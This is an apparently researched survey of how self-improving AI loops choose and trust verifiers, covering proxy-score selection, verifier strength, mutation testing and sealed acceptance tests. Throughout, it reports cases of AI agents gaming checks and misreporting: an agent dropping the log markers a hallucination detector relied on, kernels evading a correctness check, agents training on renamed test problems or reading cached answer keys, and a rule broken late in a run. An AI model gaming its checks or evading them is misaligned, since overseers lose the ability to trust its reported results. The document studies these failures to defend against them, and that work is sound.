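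Even a small flaw in a proxy score can make selection go wrong. Suppose all possible answers are ranked by proxy score from 0 to 1, and each answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worthless because they exploit a flaw in the score. A check on ordinary candidates would find the score almost perfectly accurate. An answer picked at random is worth 0.45 on average. The highest-scoring of four random answers is worth 0.62 on average, but the highest-scoring of fifty is worth only 0.07, because it comes from the worthless 5% more than nine times in ten.

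Kwa and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Gao's results. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that error and true value were not independent, and that the features that inflated the proxy scores also made the answers worse.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a remedy they call hedging. The system either stops at the number of candidates where true value peaks or picks among the high scorers with weighted odds instead of always taking the top one. In an experiment where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses, hedging with weighted odds raised the expected true value by 10% once there were about fifty candidates. To locate the peak, the operator needs a sample of answers with trusted scores. In a self-improvement loop, the peak would probably move as the candidates changed, so the operator would have to keep collecting such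 scores.

### Luck, gaps and tampering

So far E has been a single quantity, but errors arise in different ways and need different remedies.

A candidate can do well on one run of the test by chance. Repeating the test with fresh randomness removes most of this lucky noise.

When a test has a gap, a candidate can reliably earn a high score by doing something the test accepts but people did not want. Repeating the test will give the same misleading score, so a different test is needed to expose the mistake.

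Tampering means that the candidate changes the measurement itself, for example the scoring code or the records the verifier reads. The number is then wrong even if the test has no gaps, and the remedy is to put the measurement out of the candidate's reach. (A system that writes its own tests has an even easier route.)

Well-known benchmarks have accepted wrong solutions and been open to tampering. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong patches a year after developers had screened all 500 by hand. It also cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the verifier ran its tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify.

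Researchers often call the use of gaps and tampering "reward hacking", although neither requires a scheming agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

One of the clearest cases of tampering comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in long sessions sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to reduce this fault.

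The detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each candidate attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to 1 point for a log without imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools properly throughout.

Over 150 cycles, the second-best version scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as filtering out text about tools that had not run. The best version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. The model invented tool results as before, but this version had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

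Selecting the top scorer would have kept the version that gamed the check over the honest one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them therefore seems to help, but it was not enough here because the verifier still relied on evidence that the candidate's own code produced. The edit looks harmless, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a more structured format. The published record does not establish whether the model meant to defeat the check.

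### Sakana's kernels

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a loop that speeds up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel. The loop then prompts the models with up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, to generate new ones. A verifier checks each new kernel's output against PyTorch's and measures its running time. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and a few kernels appeared to be more than fifty times faster.

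Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". Within days the company admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

That September, the same team ran a revised loop on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few such extreme values can dominate an average when the score has no upper limit. The drop is only a rough measure of how much of the gain was false, because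 the excluded tasks may also have had more or less room for real gains.

Other groups found further gaps in the same benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists programs that passed by calling an existing library and programs that contained a new kernel but never used it. The lab revised its tasks and tests in response.

Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 kernels remains in use, and researchers who compare their results with it now have to screen it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the fastest supposedly correct kernel that had not gamed the test. Training a model on the archive without such a check would risk teaching it the exploits.

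### When training scores stop tracking ability

Autonomous post-training provides some of the best recent measurements of a score that stops tracking ability. Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and agents can now run it by repeatedly changing the data or method, training the model and testing it. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) ran four rounds of this on a 30-billion-parameter model for a puzzle-solving competition. In each round, eight agents worked in parallel to raise an internal development score, with no human help between rounds. The competition's public leaderboard provided an outside score.

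| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3 the agents raised the results on equation puzzles, which had been stuck at about 0.65, to as much as 0.82. The development score jumped, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For round 4 the system told its agents to distrust development gains that did not also appear on the leaderboard, and even to look for changes that lowered the development score. The leaderboard score then rose to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

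Shi and colleagues present this reversal as a discovery by the loop. That is generous, because under its fixed rules the leaderboard already outranked the development score and a gap between them counted as a signal. The more useful lesson for an overseer is that the loop had a second score to compare with the first. But that second score was not a sealed test, because the loop read the leaderboard after each round and used it to choose its next steps. The last hundredth of a point may therefore be partly due to the winner's curse. Shi and colleagues also ran only one campaign, and they report that differences between training runs were large enough to obscure small gains.

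The outside score at least kept rising in that campaign, but Pu and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance scores rose while correctness, measured from outside, fell.

Gains on a development score can also carry over well to held-out tasks. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours to post-train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents saw their results on a six-task development suite but could not change the evaluator, and they did not know a held-out suite existed. The development score rose from 15.9 to 67.3 and the held-out score from 9.2 to 48.2.

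The held-out gain looks smaller, but the vendor's assistant version of the model shows a similar gap between the suites, with scores of 66.5 and 47.9. If selection over 255 full evaluations had badly inflated the development score, the agents' model should have trailed the vendor's on the held-out suite, but it was slightly ahead. This is good evidence that the gains were real for the six abilities that both suites test, but it is not evidence about safety or about abilities that neither suite covers.

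### Whether better models stop gaming

Some evidence supports the hope that this problem will fade as developers train models that understand what people want and respect it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours to post-train a small model for a particular benchmark and told them not to train on the test questions. A language model then audited the code and data from each run, and it flagged none of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest score. In another case, Claude considered using a ready-made model, reread its instructions and went back to the permitted one.

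The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, also drew the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one run it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding such exploits. But their figures don't show a simple trend, since two much weaker agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, also trained on test questions. The differences probably depend more on how developers trained each model than on capability alone. The auditor may also have missed some cases, so an agent with no flags may still have cheated.

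An agent that knows a rule may still break it during a long run. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid models. At hour seven, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see. Newer models have since replaced all of these models. Athanor's agents ran on one of the newer models and produced gains that carried over to new questions. But Athanor also locked the evaluator and screened the training data, so we can't tell how much of that result was due to the model's honesty and how much to the safeguards.

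Part of the problem would remain even if the model never cheated, because a model can score well through random noise in the score or by accidentally exploiting a gap in the test. Shi and colleagues describe no rule-breaking in the round where their development score diverged from the leaderboard score.

Selection also magnifies rare lapses. Suppose a model games the score in one candidate in 100, and gamed candidates usually score highest. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is gamed, and a gamed candidate will then probably win. If its successors inherit the trick, or if training on such wins teaches the model wider misbehaviour, the harm can outlast the cycle in which it began. If the model gamed the score in only one candidate in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 10% among 100 candidates, but return to 63% among 1,000.

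## Choosing a verifier and measuring how far to trust it

In a loop that runs without human review, the verifier's verdict is the only evidence that a candidate is better than the incumbent. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, argue that this limits how much a loop can achieve. If the verdicts are unrelated to quality, the loop merely swaps one version for another, even when many of the proposed changes are good. The operator therefore has to choose the verifier carefully and then measure how often it is wrong.

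### From proof checkers to self-assessment

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks verifiers by reliability, with proof checkers and similar formal tools first. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so a loop can search indefinitely without getting a false statement accepted. The checker doesn't test anything outside the formal statement. A proof that a program always returns a sorted list doesn't show that the program is fast or that its users need a sorted list.

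Tests, compilers and benchmarks come second. They run the candidate and compare the result with what was expected. Their results are reliable only for the cases they cover, so a sorting program can pass ten tests and still crash on an empty list. The survey adds that loops eventually game any fixed benchmark.

The third kind of verifier is a trained judge, which is either a reward model or a general language model instructed to grade. Trained judges can assess a conversation or a research plan, for which nobody can write a test, but they miss faults they don't understand, and candidates can learn to produce what these judges score highly. One study in the survey found that such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. In another study, twelve leading models assessed the soundness of 1,099 research proposals,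 and all of them tended to be optimistic. A written list of criteria, called a rubric, makes a judge's verdicts easier for people to check.

Self-assessment comes last. The model's confidence, or the agreement among several of its answers, takes almost no effort to measure and is available for any task. But a model is often confident when it is wrong, and training on confidence reinforces those mistakes. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the later rounds mostly reworded the earlier ones. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the amount of new information rise again.

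The survey reports that loops with more reliable verifiers have shown stronger improvement, but calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The tasks may explain part of the pattern, since proof checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, where language models are strong anyway. The ranking also compares kinds of verifier, so a careful judge may well beat a careless test suite. It also takes the objective as given. Even with a perfect verifier, a loop can keep working on a question that no longer matters, and nothing inside the loop would reveal this.

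### AlphaEvolve and its fixed evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how much a loop can do with a strong executable verifier. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. Gemini models propose altered programs, the evaluation function runs and scores each one, and the better programs become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use the system.

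Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They illustrate the approach with the search for a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or four-link loops. An evaluator can count the links and subtract a penalty for each triangle or four-link loop. A computer can calculate this score exactly, and the same network always gets the same score.

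For most problems, AlphaEvolve wrote search programs instead of the mathematical objects themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and was scored on that object. The programs were often hard to understand, but this mattered less than it would for a coding agent, because the evaluator judged the object and people could examine it directly.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solutions to about three quarters of more than 50 open problems and improved on them in a fifth. The system also sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this is a small case of self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers were by then regularly using the system in designing the company's next AI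 chips.

Even here the verifier needed a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues say the choice of verifier is critical to the quality of the results. They also found that AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as solutions improved, and sometimes struggled otherwise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes mathematicians spending months on the gap between what they wanted and what their evaluation functions rewarded. Candidates could not tamper with the fixed function, but some raised their scores by returning a type of data it was not written to handle.

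*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar problems outside mathematics. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The scores were noisy, so the researchers averaged them over several random starts. Measures that the system was not optimising also lagged behind the ones it was optimising. They advise tracking these other measures from the beginning, and doing a short run first so that the evaluator can be repaired before a long one.

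A loop can also search with a weaker verifier and check the result with a stronger one. In one problem about sets in finite geometries, AlphaEvolve found a general construction by testing it on examples. A second system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction always works, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify.

### Finding solutions faster and accepting more of them

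A loop's score can rise because the system has become better at finding solutions the verifier would always have accepted, or because the loop now accepts solutions it used to rule out. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these two causes with a toy problem small enough to analyse completely.

The task is to repair a program with eight true-or-false inputs. Seven gates combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one output remains. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), and all seven start as AND. The verifier has a table of the correct output for all 256 combinations of inputs. It either accepts a candidate or returns the first combination on which the candidate is wrong. A permission setting determines which gates the repair program may change.

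Lu compared two ways of searching. Blind search tries the candidates in a fixed order. Guided search follows the same order but stores every counterexample the verifier returns, and skips any candidate that would fail on one of them.

| Gates open to change | Targets that can be accepted | Average verifier calls, blind | Average verifier calls, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four next to the inputs | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
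| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With all gates open, guided search needed about a hundredth as many verifier calls, but both methods eventually solved the same 2,187 targets. Feedback made the search faster but did not widen what the loop could accept. The saving in total computing is smaller because guided search still has to examine the candidates it skips. The comparison covers 36,864 paired runs, including some with a four-input version of the problem.

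Opening more gates did widen it. One target is "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are". When the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, the correct output is true. Every kind of gate returns false when both its inputs are false, so the half of the program that handles the last four inputs returns false whatever gates it contains. A final AND gate makes the whole output false, so no search method can solve this target while the final gate is locked as AND.

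An overseer can treat faster search under the same verifier and permissions as ordinary progress. Accepting a wider range of solutions changes what the loop is allowed to do, and someone should approve it as such. The operator cannot use the score to tell which has happened, and so needs a record of changes to both the permissions and the verifier. Comparing components one at a time can mislead, because moving a check from the surrounding code into the verifier changes both components but not what the loop accepts. Lu's experiment involved no language model, and nobody can list every acceptable solution for a real coding agent. The distinction still applies to such agents, but proving which kind of change has occurred is much harder.

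### Measuring verifier strength

To measure how far to trust a verifier, an operator needs a set of attempts and a trusted reference, such as a slow program, an expert panel or a fixed set of labelled examples. Verifier strength is the agreement between the verifier's verdicts and the reference's. Wang and Qi measure it with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

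They tested a language-model judge on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, here those of an airline. The reference was mainly a program that checked whether the airline's database ended up in the correct state. The judge and the reference assessed the same 80 attempts:

| | Reference passes | Reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 30 | 4 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 38 |

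The correlation multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

strength = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 1,108 / 1,580 = 0.70

The judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that were correct, was 68 out of 80, or 85%. Accuracy is easier to understand but can badly mislead when most candidates are good, or most are bad. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are good. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and catches none of the bad ones. Another judge rejects eight of the ten bad candidates and, by mistake, nine of the good ones. Its accuracy is only 89%. The Matthews correlation gives the second judge 0.56 and the first 0. (For a judge that always returns the same verdict the formula gives 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention.)

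A verifier's strength does not indicate whether it errs more by accepting bad changes or by rejecting good ones. Wang and Qi's judge accepted 10% of the attempts that the reference rejected, and rejected 21% of those it accepted. A second verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a strength of 0.67, but its error rates were roughly reversed, with 21% false accepts and 12% false rejects. A false reject discards a good change, while a false accept puts a bad one into the system. Where bad changes would do serious harm, Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on false accepts.

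The figure of 0.70 is also less certain than it would be with 80 independent attempts. The attempts were four tries at each of 20 tasks, and the judge's mistakes were clustered. All four false accepts came from one task, and all eight false rejects came from two. When Wang and Qi allowed for this by resampling whole tasks, the plausible range for the strength ran from 0.36 to 1.00, and the upper bound on the rate of false accepts rose from 20% to about 37%.

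Good evidence that a verifier rarely accepts bad attempts requires many different tasks. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts, the chance that it makes no mistake on 59 independent ones is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. To show that the rate is at most 5%, an operator therefore needs about 59 attempts that the reference fails, each on a separate task, and the verifier must reject all of them.

Asking the same judge several times rarely solves the problem. Lu proves that if the checks are independent and each is wrong at most a third of the time on every case, the majority verdict of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for 83 checks. But the clustered errors suggest that a language model that misreads a case will usually misread it again, and a majority vote then makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Lu stresses that repeated agreement does not show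 that a judge is right.

A measurement of a verifier's strength holds only for the model, prompt and request settings used to make it. Wang and Qi treat the strength as unmeasured once any of these changes. Running the verifier again on the same labelled attempts then gives a new measurement with fairly little effort.

### A judge that always returns the same score

Wang and Qi have good reason for this caution. Their company, Uniphore, runs a platform that improves customers' agents automatically. Before the platform trains a model on records of past work, a language-model judge scores the training set for diversity from 0 to 1. The judge is supposed to give a set a higher score when its examples come from many different starting tasks and a lower score when a few of those tasks supply most of them. The staff had assumed that the judge worked because it always returned a score.

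In a test with three starting tasks, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, even though the share of examples from the most common task ranged from a third to more than four fifths and the prompt stated that share as a number. The judge also returned 0.250 when the researchers deleted every mention of this imbalance from the prompt.

In 9 of the study's 37 configurations, the score stayed constant at all four levels of imbalance, and no configuration raised an error. All nine used the platform's regular judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, responded to imbalance on identical inputs. The small judge also worked in some configurations, so size doesn't fully explain the failures. With six starting tasks, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. For another agent, it worked with three starting tasks but failed with four, five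 and eight. A successful test of one configuration is therefore weak evidence that the judge will work in another.

Wang and Qi propose a simple check that exposes this fault:

1. Copy a real input to the judge.
2. Remove the property that the judge is supposed to assess. Delete it completely; a neutral value is not enough.
3. Run both versions the same number of times and compare the scores.

An operator can check whether a judge responds to a property by removing that property from the agent's record and comparing the scores. For a judge meant to penalise careless file deletion, the operator would remove every deletion and see whether the score rises. If the scores are the same, the judge is ignoring the property. The check took 40 calls on one platform. A change in the score shows only that the judge responds to the property, so the operator still has to measure whether it responds correctly.

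Wang and Qi also recommend checking that request settings take effect. Three of theirs did not, including a required output format that the company's own gateway dropped from each request without reporting it. The diversity judge became reliable on imbalance once its prompt included a numeric rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples. It followed this rule in all 30 runs, whereas the original wording never produced a score that low on the same inputs.

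They describe a verifier of this kind as one that approves anything. A constant score below the acceptance threshold would also stop the loop from selecting, but by blocking everything, which someone would probably notice sooner.

### Whether weaker verifiers choose worse changes

Wang and Qi's experiment did not establish that a weaker verifier chooses worse changes. They used the reference to score eight versions of the airline agent's instructions, some deliberately weakened. Then they flipped a random share of the reference's verdicts to imitate weaker verifiers. Flipping 10% gives a strength of about 0.80, and flipping half gives 0. For each level, they chose the version with the best score and measured how much worse it did on 20 held-out tasks than the version chosen with the unflipped verdicts.

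The average loss rose from zero at full strength to 6.7 percentage points at zero strength. This trend was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, about retail, showed no trend.

This test is too weak to be good evidence that the verifier's strength is unimportant. The version chosen with the true verdicts was only 6.9 points better than the average version, so even a random choice could not lose much. Wang and Qi estimate that confirming the effect would take about 220 held-out tasks.

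Random flips are also a mild kind of error. If 40% of verdicts are flipped, two candidates that truly pass 60% and 50% of their tasks will appear to pass 52% and 50%, so the better one still comes out ahead given enough runs. If a real judge is wrong about the same task every time, more runs don't correct the error, and the judge may consistently favour the worse candidate. A real judge with a strength of 0.70 could therefore do more damage than the experiment suggests at that strength.

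There is no universal minimum strength either. In the experiment, losses began to appear at a strength of 0.41 when the verifier averaged 60 runs per candidate, at 0.56 with 30 runs and at 0.49 with 15. Wang and Qi suggest that operators find their own threshold by deciding how much loss they can tolerate, then collecting candidates that clearly differ in quality and weakening the reference step by step until the loss could plausibly exceed that limit.

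### Testing the tests with altered programs

Software engineers have an older way to measure a test suite without collecting labelled attempts. They make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as "more than 3" changed to "at least 3". A suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and its mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. The mutation score is a more demanding measure than coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking the result.

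*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to build better tests for self-modifying agents. Its system, TeSearch, asks a language model to write a test suite, marks the lines that no test runs and the mutants that no test catches, and asks for a better suite. It rates each suite by multiplying coverage by mutation score, and it also looks for small suites because the loop has to run them on every proposed change. The final ratings use mutants that were not used in the search. With Claude Opus 4.8, the finished suites averaged 0.976 with 29 tests each, compared with 0.895 and 67 tests for the best competing method.

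The more relevant experiment tested changes that an agent might make to itself. Cheng and colleagues took eight parts of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, and had GPT-5.4 revise each part 64 times. Half of the instructions asked for an improvement that left behaviour unchanged, and the rest asked for a similar edit that went wrong in a specific way. Two people then checked the results, which left 217 revisions that changed behaviour and 253 that preserved it.

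The tests that came with the agent rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions, and TeSearch's suites rejected 59.9%. The gap was widest in the parts that read the model's output or prepare its input. For the part that reads commands written as plain text, the agent's own tests caught 1 of the 25 behaviour-changing revisions, and TeSearch's caught 14. TeSearch wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions (4.0%), while the agent's own tests rejected none. A decision took about 3.5 seconds and needed no call to a model.

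A reviewer could easily approve many of these revisions. One made the program read the clock only at startup, so every later message to the model carried the same outdated time. Another made the program check for the agent's completion signal only after a failed command, so a successful submission no longer ended the session. Neither edit would necessarily produce an error message.

On these 470 revisions, TeSearch has a strength of 0.61, measured by the Matthews correlation, compared with 0.39 for the agent's own tests. This is a large improvement, but TeSearch still missed 87 of the 217 revisions that changed behaviour. The revisions came from a fixed list of known mistakes, so the rates may differ for changes that a real loop proposes.

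These suites detect changes but don't show whether a change is an improvement. TeSearch requires every test to pass on the current version of the code, so its suites also preserve any faults in that version. Used alone, they would block most of the useful changes the loop is meant to make. They are better suited to the parts of a system that should stay the same while the loop improves something else and another verifier judges the improvement.

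### Verifiers written by coding agents

Most tasks from real work come without a verifier, and people write verifiers slowly and make mistakes. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. An operator may therefore want a coding agent to write the verifier. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works in the Veritas project. They gave each agent a task and its starting environment, but no correct solution and no sample attempts to practise on. They then ran the agent's verifier on attempts for which the benchmark's own tests gave a trusted verdict.

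They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, another score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. (For Wang and Qi's 80 attempts, it also comes to 0.70.) A missing verdict counted as a mistake. All the agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, and differed only in the scaffold around it:

| Benchmark | Seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
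| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific tasks) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent: a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules for fields such as finance and airlines, and nine short principles for writing verifiers. One instruction in the evidence list is useful for any loop: where the final state of the environment can settle a question, that state overrides the agent's own account, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for invented tool results lacked this protection.

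More information did not always help. On τ²-bench, adding the evidence list and the rule library without the nine principles lowered the agent's kappa from 0.56 to 0.25. The agent wrote more checks, and the extra ones rejected correct work. The advantage of Veritas also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, the model vendor's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three task benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

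Some verifiers never returned a verdict. On Terminal-Bench, the agent pi wrote the verifiers with the best judgement, with a kappa of 0.67 on the attempts they judged. But 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict, which lowered pi's overall kappa to 0.05. A loop needs an explicit rule for missing verdicts, and treating them as rejections is the safer choice.

When the generated verifiers did return a verdict, they were mostly too strict. Those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks' official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong solutions. In a self-improvement loop, a strict verifier rejects more good candidates but is less likely to let bad ones in, so one written by an agent could be a useful second check on a lenient official verifier. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers inside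 a loop, where selection would favor candidates that exploit any gap in them.

The researchers tested the benchmarks' verifiers before trusting the official verdicts, and an operator could use the same tests. The verifier has to accept a known correct solution, accept some attempts and reject others, and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. Deleting any one of its checks should change the verdict on at least one attempt; otherwise, that check has not been shown to have any effect. Finally, a person examines every attempt whose verdict differs from the one intended.

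## Keeping one test out of the system's reach

The verifiers in the Veritas project judged other agents' work. Some loops go further and let an agent rewrite both its own behaviour and the tests used to judge it, because people can't write a new specification after every edit. But the agent can then raise its score just by changing the tests, even if it never intends to cheat. A safer design keeps at least one sealed test, which the system can't write, read or alter, and from which it learns as little as possible.

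### High marks for programs that play badly

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's results on its own tests can differ from its real performance. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read its program, its tests and the results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The researchers judged the final program on 30 complete games hidden from the model. These games also behaved a little differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous command.

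All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored 0 in the actual game and random play scores about 68. Six of the 15 were Pong programs with the lowest possible score of −21, only slightly below random play's −20.7. Most of the other nine were clearly worse than random.

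Part of the gap was unavoidable, because an agent can't write tests for conditions nobody has told it about. Deployment also brings such conditions, which is a reason to have an outside test.

Some agents never found a useful program and had little reason to keep looking because their tests already passed. Others found one and then ruined it with later edits. In one run of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. It passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout. Weaker models were more likely to destroy a good strategy this way, but even the stronger models' tests did not accurately reflect the hidden conditions.

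### Why stricter tests did not help

Guo and colleagues tried two rules on Breakout with six models. One let the agent change its tests only in ways that made them stricter, and the other required a candidate to beat a trivial program. Neither rule closed the gap between self-scores and real scores, and the average final self-scores under the two rules were still between 0.78 and 1.00. Under each rule, four of the six models ended with lower real scores than with no rule. This is weak evidence that the rules did harm, because each model had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

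A stricter test is not necessarily more realistic. An agent could add dozens of demanding tests in which the paddle always responds immediately, and its program could pass them all but still miss the ball when the real game repeats a command. Requiring a candidate to beat a trivial program is also too weak, because the candidate could lose most of the incumbent's skill and still pass. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent under realistic conditions.

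### A limit on what the agent's evidence can settle

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however carefully anyone examines the evidence. Call a candidate good if it is no worse than the incumbent, and bad otherwise. If α is the gate's rate of false rejects and β its rate of false accepts, then

α + β ≥ 1 − D

where D is the distinguishability of the two kinds of candidate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad candidates produce the same set of observations (statisticians call it total variation distance). D is 1 if the evidence always separates good candidates from bad ones, and 0 if it never helps.

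The bound follows from the definition of D. A gate accepts a candidate when the candidate produces certain evidence. Good candidates produce such evidence with probability 1 − α, and bad ones with probability β. These two probabilities differ by at most D, so 1 − α − β ≤ D, which rearranges to the bound.

If D is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4. If an operator adjusts the gate to reject only 10% of good changes, the gate will accept at least 70% of bad ones. Asking the agent to look at the same evidence again cannot lower these minimums.

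The bound applies to any test, whoever wrote it. An outside test therefore helps only if it makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart, in ways that matter in real use. Self-written tests may still be informative for some tasks, since D may be high for them. The bound also doesn't show that a sealed test is the only remedy, or the smallest one that would work.

### A sealed comparison with the incumbent

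The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is called SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide which changes go in. A round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. The system rejects them if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The system runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score.
3. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same fixed set of hidden games. Their average scores are b and c.
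4. The system accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. The slack δ is a set fraction of b's size or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.
5. If the candidate falls short, the system keeps the incumbent's program and also its tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the change.

If the slack is 10% and the incumbent averages 20, for example, any candidate that averages at least 18 passes. The slack allows for chance variation between games, although small permitted losses can add up over many rounds. A candidate doesn't have to be better than the incumbent, so the rule protects what the agent has already achieved and leaves it free to explore.

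Any test that guides a search gradually gives away information about its contents, so it matters that the feedback is a single bit. Ten accept-or-reject answers allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, whereas ten exact scores could carry far more information about the hidden games. The gate's hidden games are also separate from those in the final evaluation, so the loop never selects on the score that the researchers report.

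*Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, has a similar gate. It checks that an edit touches only permitted files and leaves the protected ones identical byte for byte, then grades the result on tasks that include a held-out set. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the system holds the change for a person to review. This is a sensible precaution, since an unusually large gain may well mean that the measurement has gone wrong.

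Hiding the test file is not enough if the system can read the answers somewhere else. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on loops that rewrote prompts for commercial work such as contract analysis. Some agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys cached in their environment, when their true capability was 68%.

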